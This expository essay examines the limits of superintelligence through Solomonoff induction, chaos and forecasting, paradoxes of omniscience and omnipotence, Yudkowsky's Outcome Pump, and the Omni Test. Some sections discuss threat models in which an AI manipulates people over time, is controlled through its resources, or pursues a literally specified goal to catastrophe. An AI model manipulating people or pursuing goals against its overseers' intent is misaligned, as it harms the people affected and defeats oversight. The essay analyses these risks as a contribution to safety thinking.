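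Finally, titotal revealed that both pictures in his essay, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer-generated. The programs that made them used neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

Readers who defended Yudkowsky replied that titotal was judging a theory's simplicity by how easy it is to calculate with. Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by length, and Einstein's equations are very short for someone who already knows the geometry. They also argued that real apples depend on chemistry, so a reasoner that worked out which laws permit apples might arrive at modern physics. One reader estimated that the laws would take up less than a kilobyte, compared with a couple of megabytes for an image.

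In response to the last argument, another reader pointed out that the laws are only a small part of the hypothesis. To explain the picture, the agent must also suppose that there is a camera, that it is near a planet of a certain size, and that apples grow there. These details are the long address described in *Complexity and Intelligence*, and specifying them would use most of the information in the frame. A hypothesis with slightly wrong laws and a simpler account of the camera could easily score better.

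Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible if he meant only that the agent would think of general relativity. Einstein started from the observation that a person in a closed, accelerating rocket would see objects fall just as they do on Earth, so titotal's spaceship is a step towards the theory he says the agent could not reach. But thinking of a theory does not give the agent a good reason to believe it, and titotal argues persuasively that three frames could not provide one. He also acknowledges that no real AI would be so short of information, since it could read a physics textbook.

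### Why better measurements buy so little time

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the starting error is d₀, the error after a time t is

d(t) = d₀ · e^(λt)

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives the prediction horizon:

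T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Because of the logarithm, the horizon grows very slowly as measurements improve. Suppose a forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.1 degrees, the largest tolerable error is 3.2 degrees, and errors double every two days, which is a typical estimate for large weather systems. The error can double five times before it reaches the limit, so the horizon is ten days. Thermometers a million times better would allow about 20 more doublings, or another 40 days, for a total of about 50 days, which is still short of the 60 that the test question asks for.

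Heninger and Johnson argue from this kind of growth that prediction has a ceiling. They point out that errors have many sources, including imprecise instruments, rounding in calculations, outside disturbances, heat and quantum effects. Perfect knowledge of the laws would remove only the errors that come from using a theory in untested conditions.

Pinball is the clearest example. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a ball that bounces without friction between three round discs, which have radius R = 2 centimetres and are at least L = 5 centimetres apart. Two balls that approach a disc side by side, a tiny distance apart, hit its curved edge at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions and separate further on the way to the next disc. The gap grows by a factor of at least 2L/R = 5 with every bounce.

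If a player can aim the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error exceeds six centimetres after four bounces. If the initial error were only the size of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces would still be 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next one. This millionfold improvement in aim gains the player fewer than nine bounces.

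Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems too strict. The principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, and the limit is much looser for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it would allow an initial error as small as around 10^-17 metres, which is enough to predict about 22 bounces. The conclusion barely changes, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

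### Is there a fixed limit for the weather?

According to the formula, a forecaster with good enough instruments could see as far ahead as they liked. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this isn't true of the atmosphere. Small swirls of air change much faster than large ones, so errors about them also grow faster. An error about a gust soon becomes an error about a thundercloud, then a storm system, and finally the weather of a whole continent.

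This means that measuring ever smaller swirls gains less and less time. As an illustration, imagine that errors take five days to spread from storm systems to the largest weather patterns. In a common model of turbulence, each step between smaller sizes, halving the size every time, takes about 0.63 times as long as the one above it. The total time is then

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

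The horizon never passes 13.5 days, however small the swirls that the instruments can detect, unless the measurement is perfect. In Lorenz's own model, forecasters could predict clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. If the small swirls contained much less energy, better measurements could extend the forecast without a fixed limit.

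Many meteorologists put the practical limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested this in 2025 using GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of weather records. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the actual weather as closely as possible. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed more accurate than historical averages for more than 30 days.

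Vonich and Hakim's experiment shows that small changes to the starting conditions can make a forecast much better, but finding those changes required knowing the later weather. Some of the changes also compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%.

Such models may also be unable to test Lorenz's argument. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors seen in physical simulations. A model without that growth would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit may be too low, but the experiment does not show that there is no limit, and it gives little reason to expect that a 60-day forecast is possible.

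A superintelligence could still give a good estimate of the chance of rain on that day. Heninger and Johnson note that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict its exact behaviour. For example, a forecaster can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing the temperature on any one day. A better reasoner could make fuller use of influences that change slowly, such as ocean temperatures. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably, so even this kind of forecast is impossible.

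### Are people as unpredictable as the weather?

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or in an orderly way. Their case depends on an unbroken chain in which disturbances the size of an atom grow until they affect a whole brain. AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, considers such a chain likely for at least some parts of the brain in some circumstances, but hard to prove.

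If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people over a long period, because it could not foresee how a particular person would react to everything it said. Heninger and Johnson also think it would be much harder to copy a brain in software. Engineers would like to replace each neuron with a model that has only a few variables, but if a neuron amplifies disturbances from its proteins, the model would have to include the proteins, and perhaps even the atoms.

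Chaos is a stronger objection to predicting exactly what someone will do next month than to building a mind like theirs. Two forecasts that start from slightly different conditions both produce realistic weather, though not the same weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might diverge from the original and still think and act much as that person could have. One reader of the essay argued that a random number generator could supply any randomness a brain needs.

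### Steering instead of forecasting

AI Impacts links these limits on prediction to a more general limit on skill. Many tasks require an agent to predict the results of each of its choices, and an agent that can't do this can't become very good at them. Heninger draws the same conclusion about pinball.

But some people are extremely good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely goes near the chaotic part of the table. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Another commenter called the argument a non sequitur, because the number of predictable bounces doesn't affect how well anyone can play, and the best strategy would be the same if the limit were 120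 bounces instead of 12.

An agent can also correct errors before they grow large. A robot could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the robot would then correct it again. It could continue for as long as its power lasted, without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead.

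Engineers rely on this kind of feedback. The commenter gives the example of the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor, which would escape within milliseconds if left alone. Fast but fairly simple controllers hold it in place. Sometimes a system can be stabilised without measurements. A pendulum, for example, can balance upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough. The commenter thinks speed, foresight and strength can substitute for one another, so an agent that reacts quickly can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes.

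Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect, but only if the agent knows which push to make. For example, a person can change next month's weather by waving an arm, without being able to choose how it changes.

Often the best plan does not depend on the forecast. A couple who book a hall for their wedding do not need to know whether it will rain. A government that wants to limit hurricane damage can stop subsidising houses on exposed coasts years before anyone could predict a particular storm. An agent that only wanted a high pinball score might use a magnet, reprogram the machine or pay a professional to play.

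Heninger and Johnson's supporters have a good answer to some of this, which is that an agent must stay in contact with a chaotic system to steer it. If the pinball robot looked away for four bounces, it would lose track of the ball. One reader applied this to manipulation, suggesting that if an AI had to keep adjusting its influence on someone, a few weeks in the wilderness might clear that person's mind. People who react quickly can also undo an opponent's small pushes and make themselves harder to predict by tossing a coin.

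This constraint is real, but perhaps not very reassuring. It is easy to stay in contact with people who carry phones. An agent also doesn't always have to stay in contact itself, since it can leave something behind to make the corrections, as people do when they install a thermostat. And ordinary swindlers manipulate their victims without foreseeing their every thought.

Another participant in the pinball discussion argued that resources limit an agent more than chaos does. Even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Similarly, an AI without laboratories could not design a deadly virus by thought alone, so people could control it by controlling what it has access to. The reply was that people are giving AI systems as many resources as they can.

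### What good forecasters suggest

Chaos limits humans as much as it limits machines. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because it would work equally well against humans. Chimpanzees and people live under the same unpredictable weather, yet their abilities differ greatly. Whether an AI could forecast much better than people depends on how close people already are to the limit set by chaos.

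Forecasting contests provide some evidence about this. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses them to estimate how much an AI might improve on humans. In the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, volunteers gave probabilities for events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The organisers scored them from 0, for perfect forecasts, to 2, with 0.5 for someone who always said 50%. In the first year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, about the same as someone who gave every correct outcome a probability of 65%. The others scored 0.37, which corresponds to about 57%. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had improved to 0.07, or about 81%.

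The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. If chaos had limited the others' accuracy, tripling the horizon would have required vastly more precise starting information. For example, someone whose initial error was a hundredth of the tolerable error would have had to reduce it to a millionth of the tolerable error. The superforecasters had no such advantage. Many of them worked for only a few hours a day, had no special expertise on most of the questions, and probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people. They mainly reasoned better about public information, which suggests that most forecasters are well below the maximum possible accuracy.

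Sotala expects that an AI could go further than people can. According to research he cites, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can handle thousands of variables. An AI could also investigate many parts of a question at once and combine the results without writing them up for colleagues. He concludes that prediction has real limits but that an AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence.

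We can learn less from the contests about how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be. Sotala notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Some of that decline must come from accidents that no one could foresee. He repeats an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had produced girls. It would surely have been very different, but there seems to be no way to know how. The rest may come from poor reasoning or missing information, but nobody has yet found a way to measure how much of the decline these explain.

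## Can anything be omniscient or omnipotent without contradiction?

Some versions of omniscience and omnipotence are contradictory, but others appear consistent. No being could correctly tell someone everything they will do if that person is determined to do the opposite, and no machine could reliably answer every yes/no question about the universe that contains it. No agent could bring about every logically possible state of affairs either, because some depend on the past or on other people's free choices. But a being might still know every truth, or have as much power as any being could. Most philosophers who worked on these questions had God in mind, but their arguments apply to anything with the same attributes.

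### Is there such a thing as every truth?

The philosopher Patrick Grim argued in 1988 that omniscience is impossible because there is no set of all truths for anyone to know. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, disagreed, and they published their correspondence as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993).

Grim's argument relies on a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor, which says that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three truths, A, B and C, has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. Nobody can count the members of an infinite set in this way, so Cantor showed instead that any attempt to pair members with subsets leaves out at least one subset. Take this pairing:

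| Truth | Its subset | Is the truth in its own subset? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | Yes |
| B | C only | No |
| C | The empty set | No |

B and C are the truths that do not belong to the subsets paired with them. The subset containing just B and C appears nowhere in the middle column, because it differs from A's subset on whether A is included, from B's on whether B is, and from C's on whether C is. The same method finds a missing subset for any such pairing, however large the set. Turing's halting proof uses a similar argument.

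Grim then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a set T of all truths.
2. For every subset of T there is a separate truth, such as the truth that A belongs to that subset or the truth that it does not.
3. So there are at least as many truths as subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
5. So there are more truths than T contains, and T is not the set of all truths after all.

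An omniscient being's knowledge would form a set of all truths. There can be no such set, so Grim concludes that there can be no such being.

Plantinga agrees that the truths do not form a set, but asks why omniscience should require one. People can say that every proposition is either true or not true without collecting the propositions into a set. Similarly, he thinks a being could know every truth without the truths forming a set.

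Grim replied that his argument does not need sets. Suppose some property belongs to all truths and to nothing else. Cantor's argument then shows that there are more properties that apply to some of those truths than there are truths. But there is a separate truth about each of these properties, for instance that it is a property. So some truths must lack the original property.

Plantinga responded by rejecting the recipe. It assumes that, for any pairing, there is a property of lacking the property one is paired with. If every property is paired with itself, this becomes the property of not applying to oneself, which applies to itself only if it doesn't. Plantinga gave up the assumption because he found it much less obvious than the claim that every proposition is either true or not true.

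Grim objected that this was not a principle, since Plantinga would have to decide case by case which properties to reject. Even if the troublesome property is only a "condition", there is still a truth about every condition, so the same argument applies to conditions. Plantinga conceded that his solution had a drawback, but he pointed out that Grim's conclusion seems to undermine itself, because "no proposition is about all propositions" is itself about all propositions. Grim preferred to respond by asserting no conclusion and only deriving a contradiction from the assumptions of those who believe in omniscience.

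Later writers have also defended omniscience. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, sides with Plantinga and calls the argument self-referentially incoherent. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that being a truth is not a sortal property, which is roughly a property, like being a horse, that picks out a kind of thing people can count.

Plantinga is right that Grim's argument gives no reason to single out omniscience. Anyone who gives up omniscience because of it must also stop saying that no statement is both true and false, since that too is a claim about all statements. The argument does leave a real puzzle about the word "all".

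More modest kinds of omniscience avoid the puzzle. One example is a being that knows every true sentence of one fixed language, such as the language of arithmetic. Each sentence is a finite string of symbols, so the true ones form a set. Most subsets of that set have no sentence that describes them, so Grim's second step fails. The being would still know the answers of every halting oracle in the arithmetical hierarchy.

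### Predictions that defeat themselves

A being that knew every truth might still be unable to announce some of them. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, imagines someone who claims to know all the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe. This person predicts what you will do and tells you beforehand, but you have decided to do the opposite of whatever you hear. Even a simple machine could follow this policy, such as a lamp that switches off when it receives the message "on" and on when it receives "off".

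The predictor may understand the lamp perfectly. It knows that saying "on" will turn the lamp off and saying "off" will turn it on, so any prediction it announces will be false. But it could say nothing, or seal a correct prediction in an envelope where the lamp can't detect it.

An announcement comes true if it produces the outcome it predicts. No announcement to the lamp does this, but many announcements to people do. Suppose 120 people like a beach but dislike crowds, and if the radio forecasts x visitors, 120 − x of them go. A forecast of 100 brings only 20 people, but a forecast of 60 brings 60 and so comes true.

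At least one self-fulfilling forecast always exists if the forecast can be any number in a range, the outcome stays within the same range, and small changes to the forecast never make the outcome jump. At the bottom of the range the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at the top it can't be above it, so somewhere the two must be equal. A jump can prevent this. For example, if all 120 people go when the forecast is 60 or less and stay at home when it is higher, every forecast is wrong.

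Sometimes any of several predictions would come true if announced. Suppose a bank's depositors trust a predictor. If the predictor says that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. If the predictor says that the bank is safe, they leave their money in it and it survives. Perfect knowledge of the depositors does not determine which prediction to announce, so the predictor has to choose, and therefore partly controls what happens.

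Philosophers disagree about what the contrary listener proves. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish two kinds of predictability. An observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it, but it does not follow that a system inside could do the same. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a device like the lamp. If the device works, the prediction cannot be right. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) maintains that the puzzle has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

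The sealed envelope supports that last view, because the same lamp is easy to predict as long as the prediction never reaches it. But a predictor that is part of the world may find it hard to keep its predictions secret. An insurer that refuses to cover a driver reveals what it expects without announcing it, and the driver might then take more care. A machine could even read the predictor's memory.

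### Questions that defeat any machine

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that a similar problem affects every machine that tries to answer questions about its own universe. He writes u for each possible history of the universe. A device has a setup X(u), such as the data and question someone enters, and a conclusion Y(u), which is "yes" or "no". The device is supposed to find the value of some quantity Γ(u), such as tomorrow's weather.

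The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x with the following property:

In every history where X(u) = x, the device answers "yes" if Γ(u) = γ and "no" otherwise.

Someone can set up the device, ask it whether tomorrow will be cloudy or rainy, and be certain that the answer will be correct.

His first result is that for every device there is a yes/no quantity it cannot infer. The proof uses the device's own conclusion. If the question is "Will your answer be no?", both "yes" and "no" are false.

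The same trick works with a question that seems to be only about the future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe must display its answer at 11 o'clock. Take every possible state of the universe at 11 in which the display reads "yes", and use the laws of physics to work out what each becomes by noon. Call this set of noon states H. Then ask the computer whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. This assumes that the laws never turn two different states into the same one. More time, better data or a halting oracle would not help, and the computer would fail even if its program already contained the right answer.

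Wolpert returned to these results in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017). He considered whether Laplace could get around them by building a second intelligence to answer the question the first cannot answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between the two. The second might well succeed at that question. But the whole group is also a device that gives a final answer, so there will be a new question that the group cannot answer correctly.

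The second theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if their setups are independent, meaning that no setup of one restricts how anyone can set up the other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice is answering "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is *not* answering "yes". Their answers match if Bob is right and differ if Alice is right, so they cannot both be right, however clever they are. Therefore, at most one device in a group of independent devices can infer all the others.

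Wolpert also considers a device that can reproduce another's answer for every possible setup, as one computer can run another's programs. Two devices can never do this to each other, even if their setups are not independent.

The theorems leave plenty of room for accurate prediction. They rule out a guarantee of correct answers to every question, and the questions that prevent such a guarantee are contrived. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there could be some device that infers it, so the theorems don't make the weather unpredictable. He says Laplace was wrong only in a limited sense.

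Whether the theorems rule out omniscience depends on whether knowing something requires being able to answer questions about it. Wolpert thinks it does. Otherwise, he argues, a rock on the Moon might count as knowing that it is in sunlight because it is warm. If he is right, nothing inside the universe could be omniscient. But someone who has to answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will your answer be no?" may know which answer they are about to give, even though either answer would be wrong. The theorems are therefore more convincing as a limit on answering than as a limit on knowing, and they do not apply to a mind outside the universe.

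### The paradox of the stone

Can an omnipotent being make a stone too heavy for itself to lift? If it can, there is a stone it cannot lift. If it can't, there is a stone it cannot make. Either way, there seems to be something it cannot do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, René Descartes seems to have thought that an omnipotent being could bring about anything, including the impossible. Such a being could make a cube with no shape, so it could also make a stone it cannot lift and then lift it. But nobody could reason about this being, because an argument that it will do one thing rather than another shows only that the alternative is contradictory, and a contradiction would not stop it.

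Thomas Aquinas held that omnipotence covers only what is possible. If an agent has the power to do something, it must be possible for the agent to do it, and nobody could make a shapeless cube. The philosopher Earl Conee has defended the more extreme view that omnipotence extends to impossible things, by denying that power implies possibility. Most people would find it hard to say what a power to do the impossible amounts to.

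Aquinas's principle does not resolve the stone paradox by itself, because a stone that its maker cannot lift sounds possible. A carpenter, after all, can build a wardrobe too heavy for her to lift. In 1963 George Mavrodes argued that the task becomes contradictory when the maker is omnipotent, because the stone would have to be one that cannot be lifted by someone who can lift every stone. Those words do not describe a task, so being unable to do what they say is not a weakness. If the maker is not omnipotent, the paradox proves only that a being with limited power cannot do everything.

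C. Wade Savage objected in 1967 that Mavrodes assumes that omnipotence makes sense, which is the point in dispute. Savage's own solution avoids this assumption. Suppose a being can make and lift stones of every weight. Then it can't make a stone that it can't lift. But the second half of the dilemma doesn't show that the being lacks any power, because there is no weight of stone that it can't make or lift.

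Harry Frankfurt replied to Mavrodes in 1964 with a different argument. Suppose, as Descartes might, that an omnipotent being can do the impossible, and so can make a stone that it cannot lift. Then it can also do a second impossible thing and lift the stone. Critics therefore gain nothing by demanding that an omnipotent being perform a contradictory task, because they can't then use logic to show that there is something else it can't do. This argument does not prove that omnipotence is coherent, and Frankfurt could make it without believing that anyone can break the laws of logic.

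Savage's solution is the most useful of these because it explains the supposed limit as the result of two unlimited powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds another solution for a being whose omnipotence might end. If Jane were such a being, she could make an enormous stone, move it, and then give up her omnipotence. She would have made a stone that she later could not move, but she would never have been both omnipotent and unable to move it.

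### Why "anything logically possible" is too much

Philosophers could try to define omnipotence as the power to bring about any logically possible state of affairs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several that are possible and that an omnipotent agent still could not bring about:

| State of affairs | Why an omnipotent agent could not bring it about |
|---|---|
| A raindrop fell | Nobody can cause something that is already past |
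| Parmenides lectures for the first time | It is too late once he has given a lecture |
| A snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent ever exists | The agent's own existence makes this false |
| Plato freely decides to write a dialogue | If someone else causes the decision, it is not free |

The last row assumes a libertarian theory of free will, on which nothing that happens before a free choice is enough to cause it. People who think earlier events can be enough to cause a free choice would not accept that row. An ordinary person could bring about the third state by knocking a snowflake off a branch in a universe that never contains an omnipotent agent.

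In 1983 Thomas Flint and Alfred Freddoso proposed a definition of omnipotence that allows for the fixed past and other people's choices. Roughly, an agent is omnipotent if it can bring about anything that anyone could bring about in a world with the same past and the same facts about what free agents would choose.

For example, suppose Jessica would freely accept a grant if someone offered her one. An omnipotent agent can then get her to accept freely by offering it, without causing her decision. If she would freely refuse, the agent could force her to accept, but could not get her to accept freely in those circumstances. Flint and Freddoso do not count this against its omnipotence, because the agent has no control over what she would freely choose.

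Some philosophers doubt that such facts exist. If the offer neither causes Jessica to accept nor logically guarantees that she will, it is hard to see what could make it true that she would. The snowflake raises a second problem. Suppose two possible worlds have the same past. In one, no omnipotent agent ever exists, and somebody makes a snowflake fall. In the other, a man called Oscar becomes omnipotent at that moment. Flint and Freddoso's definition implies that Oscar should be able to make a snowflake fall in a world where no omnipotent agent ever exists, which is absurd.

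Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz avoid this by saying that an omnipotent agent need only control states of affairs that could start and stop again and again for ever, such as a ball rolling for seven seconds. "No omnipotent agent ever exists" does not qualify, because it could not be true, then false, then true again. If a state has several parts, each part must meet the same condition.

A seemingly simpler definition counts an agent as omnipotent if it can do everything that it is possible for that agent to do, given the past. Edward Wierenga has defended a definition of this kind. The usual counterexample is McEar, an imaginary creature that by its nature can only scratch its ear, yet would count as omnipotent. Wierenga replies that McEar is impossible, since anyone who can scratch an ear must also be able to move something to scratch it with. But a creature whose nature made it obey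 the laws of physics would raise the same problem, because it might be able to do everything possible for it and still be unable to make a mountain float.

Another approach, which Mullins prefers in *Omnipotence Has No Qualifications*, defines omnipotence as maximal power instead of listing possible actions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an agent is omnipotent if no being could have more power overall. It need not be able to do everything that every other being can do, so Plato's free choice is no objection. An agent whose power is infinite only in some narrow sense, such as one that can put a feather in infinitely many places but can't move a boulder, is not omnipotent.

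The same article argues that two omnipotent agents could not exist at once. If one tried to move a feather while the other tried to keep it still, at least one would fail, but an omnipotent agent should be able to do either. Richard Swinburne thinks several could coexist. They might never conflict if all were perfectly good and knew everything, but even perfectly good agents could have different preferences about a feather.

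Maximal power is probably the safest definition, because none of these counterexamples refutes it. It is also the least informative, since it leaves open what the most powerful possible being could do. Flint and Freddoso's definition gives a better idea of that, provided there are facts about what free people would choose.

### Three grades of possibility

Even a restricted omnipotence goes far beyond what physics allows. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature also permit it, and technically feasible if people could do it with the knowledge and equipment they have. What is feasible can therefore change from year to year.

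| Achievement | Technically feasible today? | Physically possible? | Logically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a satellite into orbit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building a planet-sized computer | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes |
| Building a halting oracle | No | Probably not, but unproved | Yes |
| Making a mountain float with nothing to hold it up | No | No | Yes |
| Writing an ordinary program that solves the halting problem | No | No | No |

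The planet-sized computer is physically possible but not feasible, and the floating mountain is logically possible but not physically possible. Nobody can feasibly build a halting oracle, but it is logically possible whether or not physics permits one. People sometimes call it logically impossible because they confuse it with the program in the last row. The forum post *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth* points out that people can reason about oracles without contradiction.

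### Is everything that physics permits achievable?

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that any physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. Suppose that no law forbade some transformation, yet people could never bring it about, whatever they knew. Their inability would be a regularity in nature, and Deutsch holds that laws of nature explain every regularity, so the laws would forbid the transformation after all.

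If he is right, a being would need only to know how, and to have enough time and materials, to do everything physically possible.

But some regularities may come from where things happen to be rather than from the laws of physics. The laws allow people to visit galaxies, yet the expansion of the universe has probably carried some galaxies too far away for anyone on Earth ever to reach. Deutsch can answer by including the starting point in the description of the task, so that the laws do forbid that journey.

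A more serious objection is that the right knowledge may be out of reach. Someone who has a 256-bit key can open an encrypted file in a moment, so opening it is achievable given the right knowledge. But if the owner has destroyed every copy of the key and the cipher has no weakness, even a planet-sized computer would take far too long to find it. Deutsch could reply that finding the key within a human lifetime is a separate task, which physics forbids. This saves the principle but makes it much less encouraging. If physics permits a cure for ageing, the knowledge it requires might be as easy to find as penicillin or as hard as the lost key, and we cannot tell which from Deutsch's argument.

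## What does imagining unlimited power show about an agent's design?

Imagining an agent with unlimited power shows which parts of its design were harmless only because it was weak. What an ordinary agent does depends on what it wants, what it knows and what it can do. To predict what a burglar will do, for instance, we have to ask whether he can pick the lock. But an agent that could bring about any outcome just by choosing it would need no methods, so what happened would depend only on which outcome its goals ranked highest.

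A designer can ask which outcome is at the top of the ranking they have written. That outcome can be alarming even when the goal sounds kind.

### A machine that grants wishes

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a stated condition comes true. If the condition is that a coin lands heads, the user tosses it once and sees heads, because time resets whenever it lands tails. The pump has no mind and does not work out how to get the result. It can't break the laws of physics, and if the condition is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before the condition is met.

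The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability, r. The chance of seeing an outcome is then proportional to

(its ordinary probability) × (1 − r)

If r is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. Someone with a machine that pays out random sums could set r at 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which would multiply the odds of $100 against $10 by ten. By extending this scale to larger sums, they could get a very large payout without knowing the largest one possible.

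Suppose a man in a wheelchair has the pump, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph of her for its scanner to match and sets r to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air and away from the centre, which meets his specification.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it resets nearly every history in which the user presses the button. This is meant to prevent results he would regret, but it doesn't prevent those in which he fails to press the button, as happens when a burning beam falls on him before he can reach it.

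He could have forbidden any outcome that scatters the building's materials, but then his mother falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. Each such rule reflects his judgement of one disaster, and there are too many disasters to list. He wants her to survive, but also to be healthy and not traumatised. He would let the family dog die to save her, but would rather not. A human rescuer shares these preferences, which is why "get my mother out" sounds like a safe request. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

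More power makes the mismatch worse. A nuclear weapon would move her further than a gas explosion, and a stronger device could throw her out of the Solar System.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface because people were citing the story as a prediction that AI would be unable to understand human values. He says the story was about how much information it takes to specify those values, and so about what designers would have to make a superintelligence want. Today's language models can easily explain why nobody would wish for the explosion, but that doesn't mean this knowledge would always guide what they do.

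Some readers think the story exaggerates the danger, because rescues are far more common than explosions that hurl people out of buildings. They think only very improbable wishes are dangerous. Suppose that without the pump the mother has a 10% chance of being rescued within 20 minutes, and a one in a million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. Her son asks only that she be at least 100 metres away after 20 minutes, and the pump resets 99.9% of the histories in which she is not. The chance of rescue then rises to about 99%, and the chance of the explosion to about one in 100,000. If he had asked for her to be 100 metres away in five seconds, no rescuer could have managed it, and an explosion might have been the most likely way for the wish to come true.

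Others replied that the pump uses physical probabilities, which may differ greatly from the user's expectations. If it is already almost physically certain that no firefighters will arrive, every escape is extremely unlikely, and nobody can say which is most likely. The pump might even produce a scanner fault that wrongly reports her as safe.

The objection is a good one against the pump, since a modest wish would probably be fulfilled mostly through ordinary events. It is no reason to worry less about an omnipotent agent, because every outcome is equally easy for such an agent and only its goals can lead it to choose a dull rescue over a spectacular one.

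### What unlimited power does to human goals

In 2008 Yudkowsky applied the same exercise to people. The economist Robin Hanson had accused him of trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would avoid taking over the world if someone gave him unlimited power. Hanson compared this to a ring of power on a pedestal, and discussed when he would grab it before somebody else did. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson already had the ring, and the question was how to use it.

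Someone with unlimited power who does nothing is still making a choice, because they leave people sick whom they could cure. Yudkowsky accepts that someone who doesn't trust themselves not to destroy the world is right to leave it alone. But unlimited power removes most other excuses. An omnipotent ruler can't claim, as an ordinary one might, that he had to spy on his opponents to prevent a revolt.

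The exercise also changed Yudkowsky's view of limited power. He had once thought people should become as intelligent as possible, as quickly as possible. When he imagined having infinite computing power, he realised that however large he made his mind, he could always make it larger, so "more" could not be the purpose of life. He began to ask how fast a person's intelligence should grow for that person to live well. Similarly, someone who could create a quadrillion people could just as easily create a quintillion, and would have to ask what makes a single life worth living.

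If an agent's goal is to have as much of something as possible, and nothing limits the amount, no outcome ranks highest. An omnipotent agent with that goal would have no best choice, just as there is no largest whole number. Real agents rarely face this problem because they run out of time or materials first.

Winning approval is an unreliable goal because, like the Regret Button, it depends on a human reaction that the agent could control. One commenter predicted that any utopia would make enemies of the people who wanted a different one. Another answered that an all-powerful ruler could change everyone's minds to make them approve. A third observed that this would mean taking over the world more completely than anyone ever has.

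### The Omni Test

Yudkowsky later turned the idea into the Omni Test, the design rule mentioned in the first section. Under this rule, an AI should stay aligned, or at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely, even if it suddenly became omniscient and omnipotent. The test applies to agents meant to act in the real world in all its variety. If the designers can predict that unlimited power might make the AI destructive, they should treat this as a bug. An AI that stops and asks its users what to do would pass.

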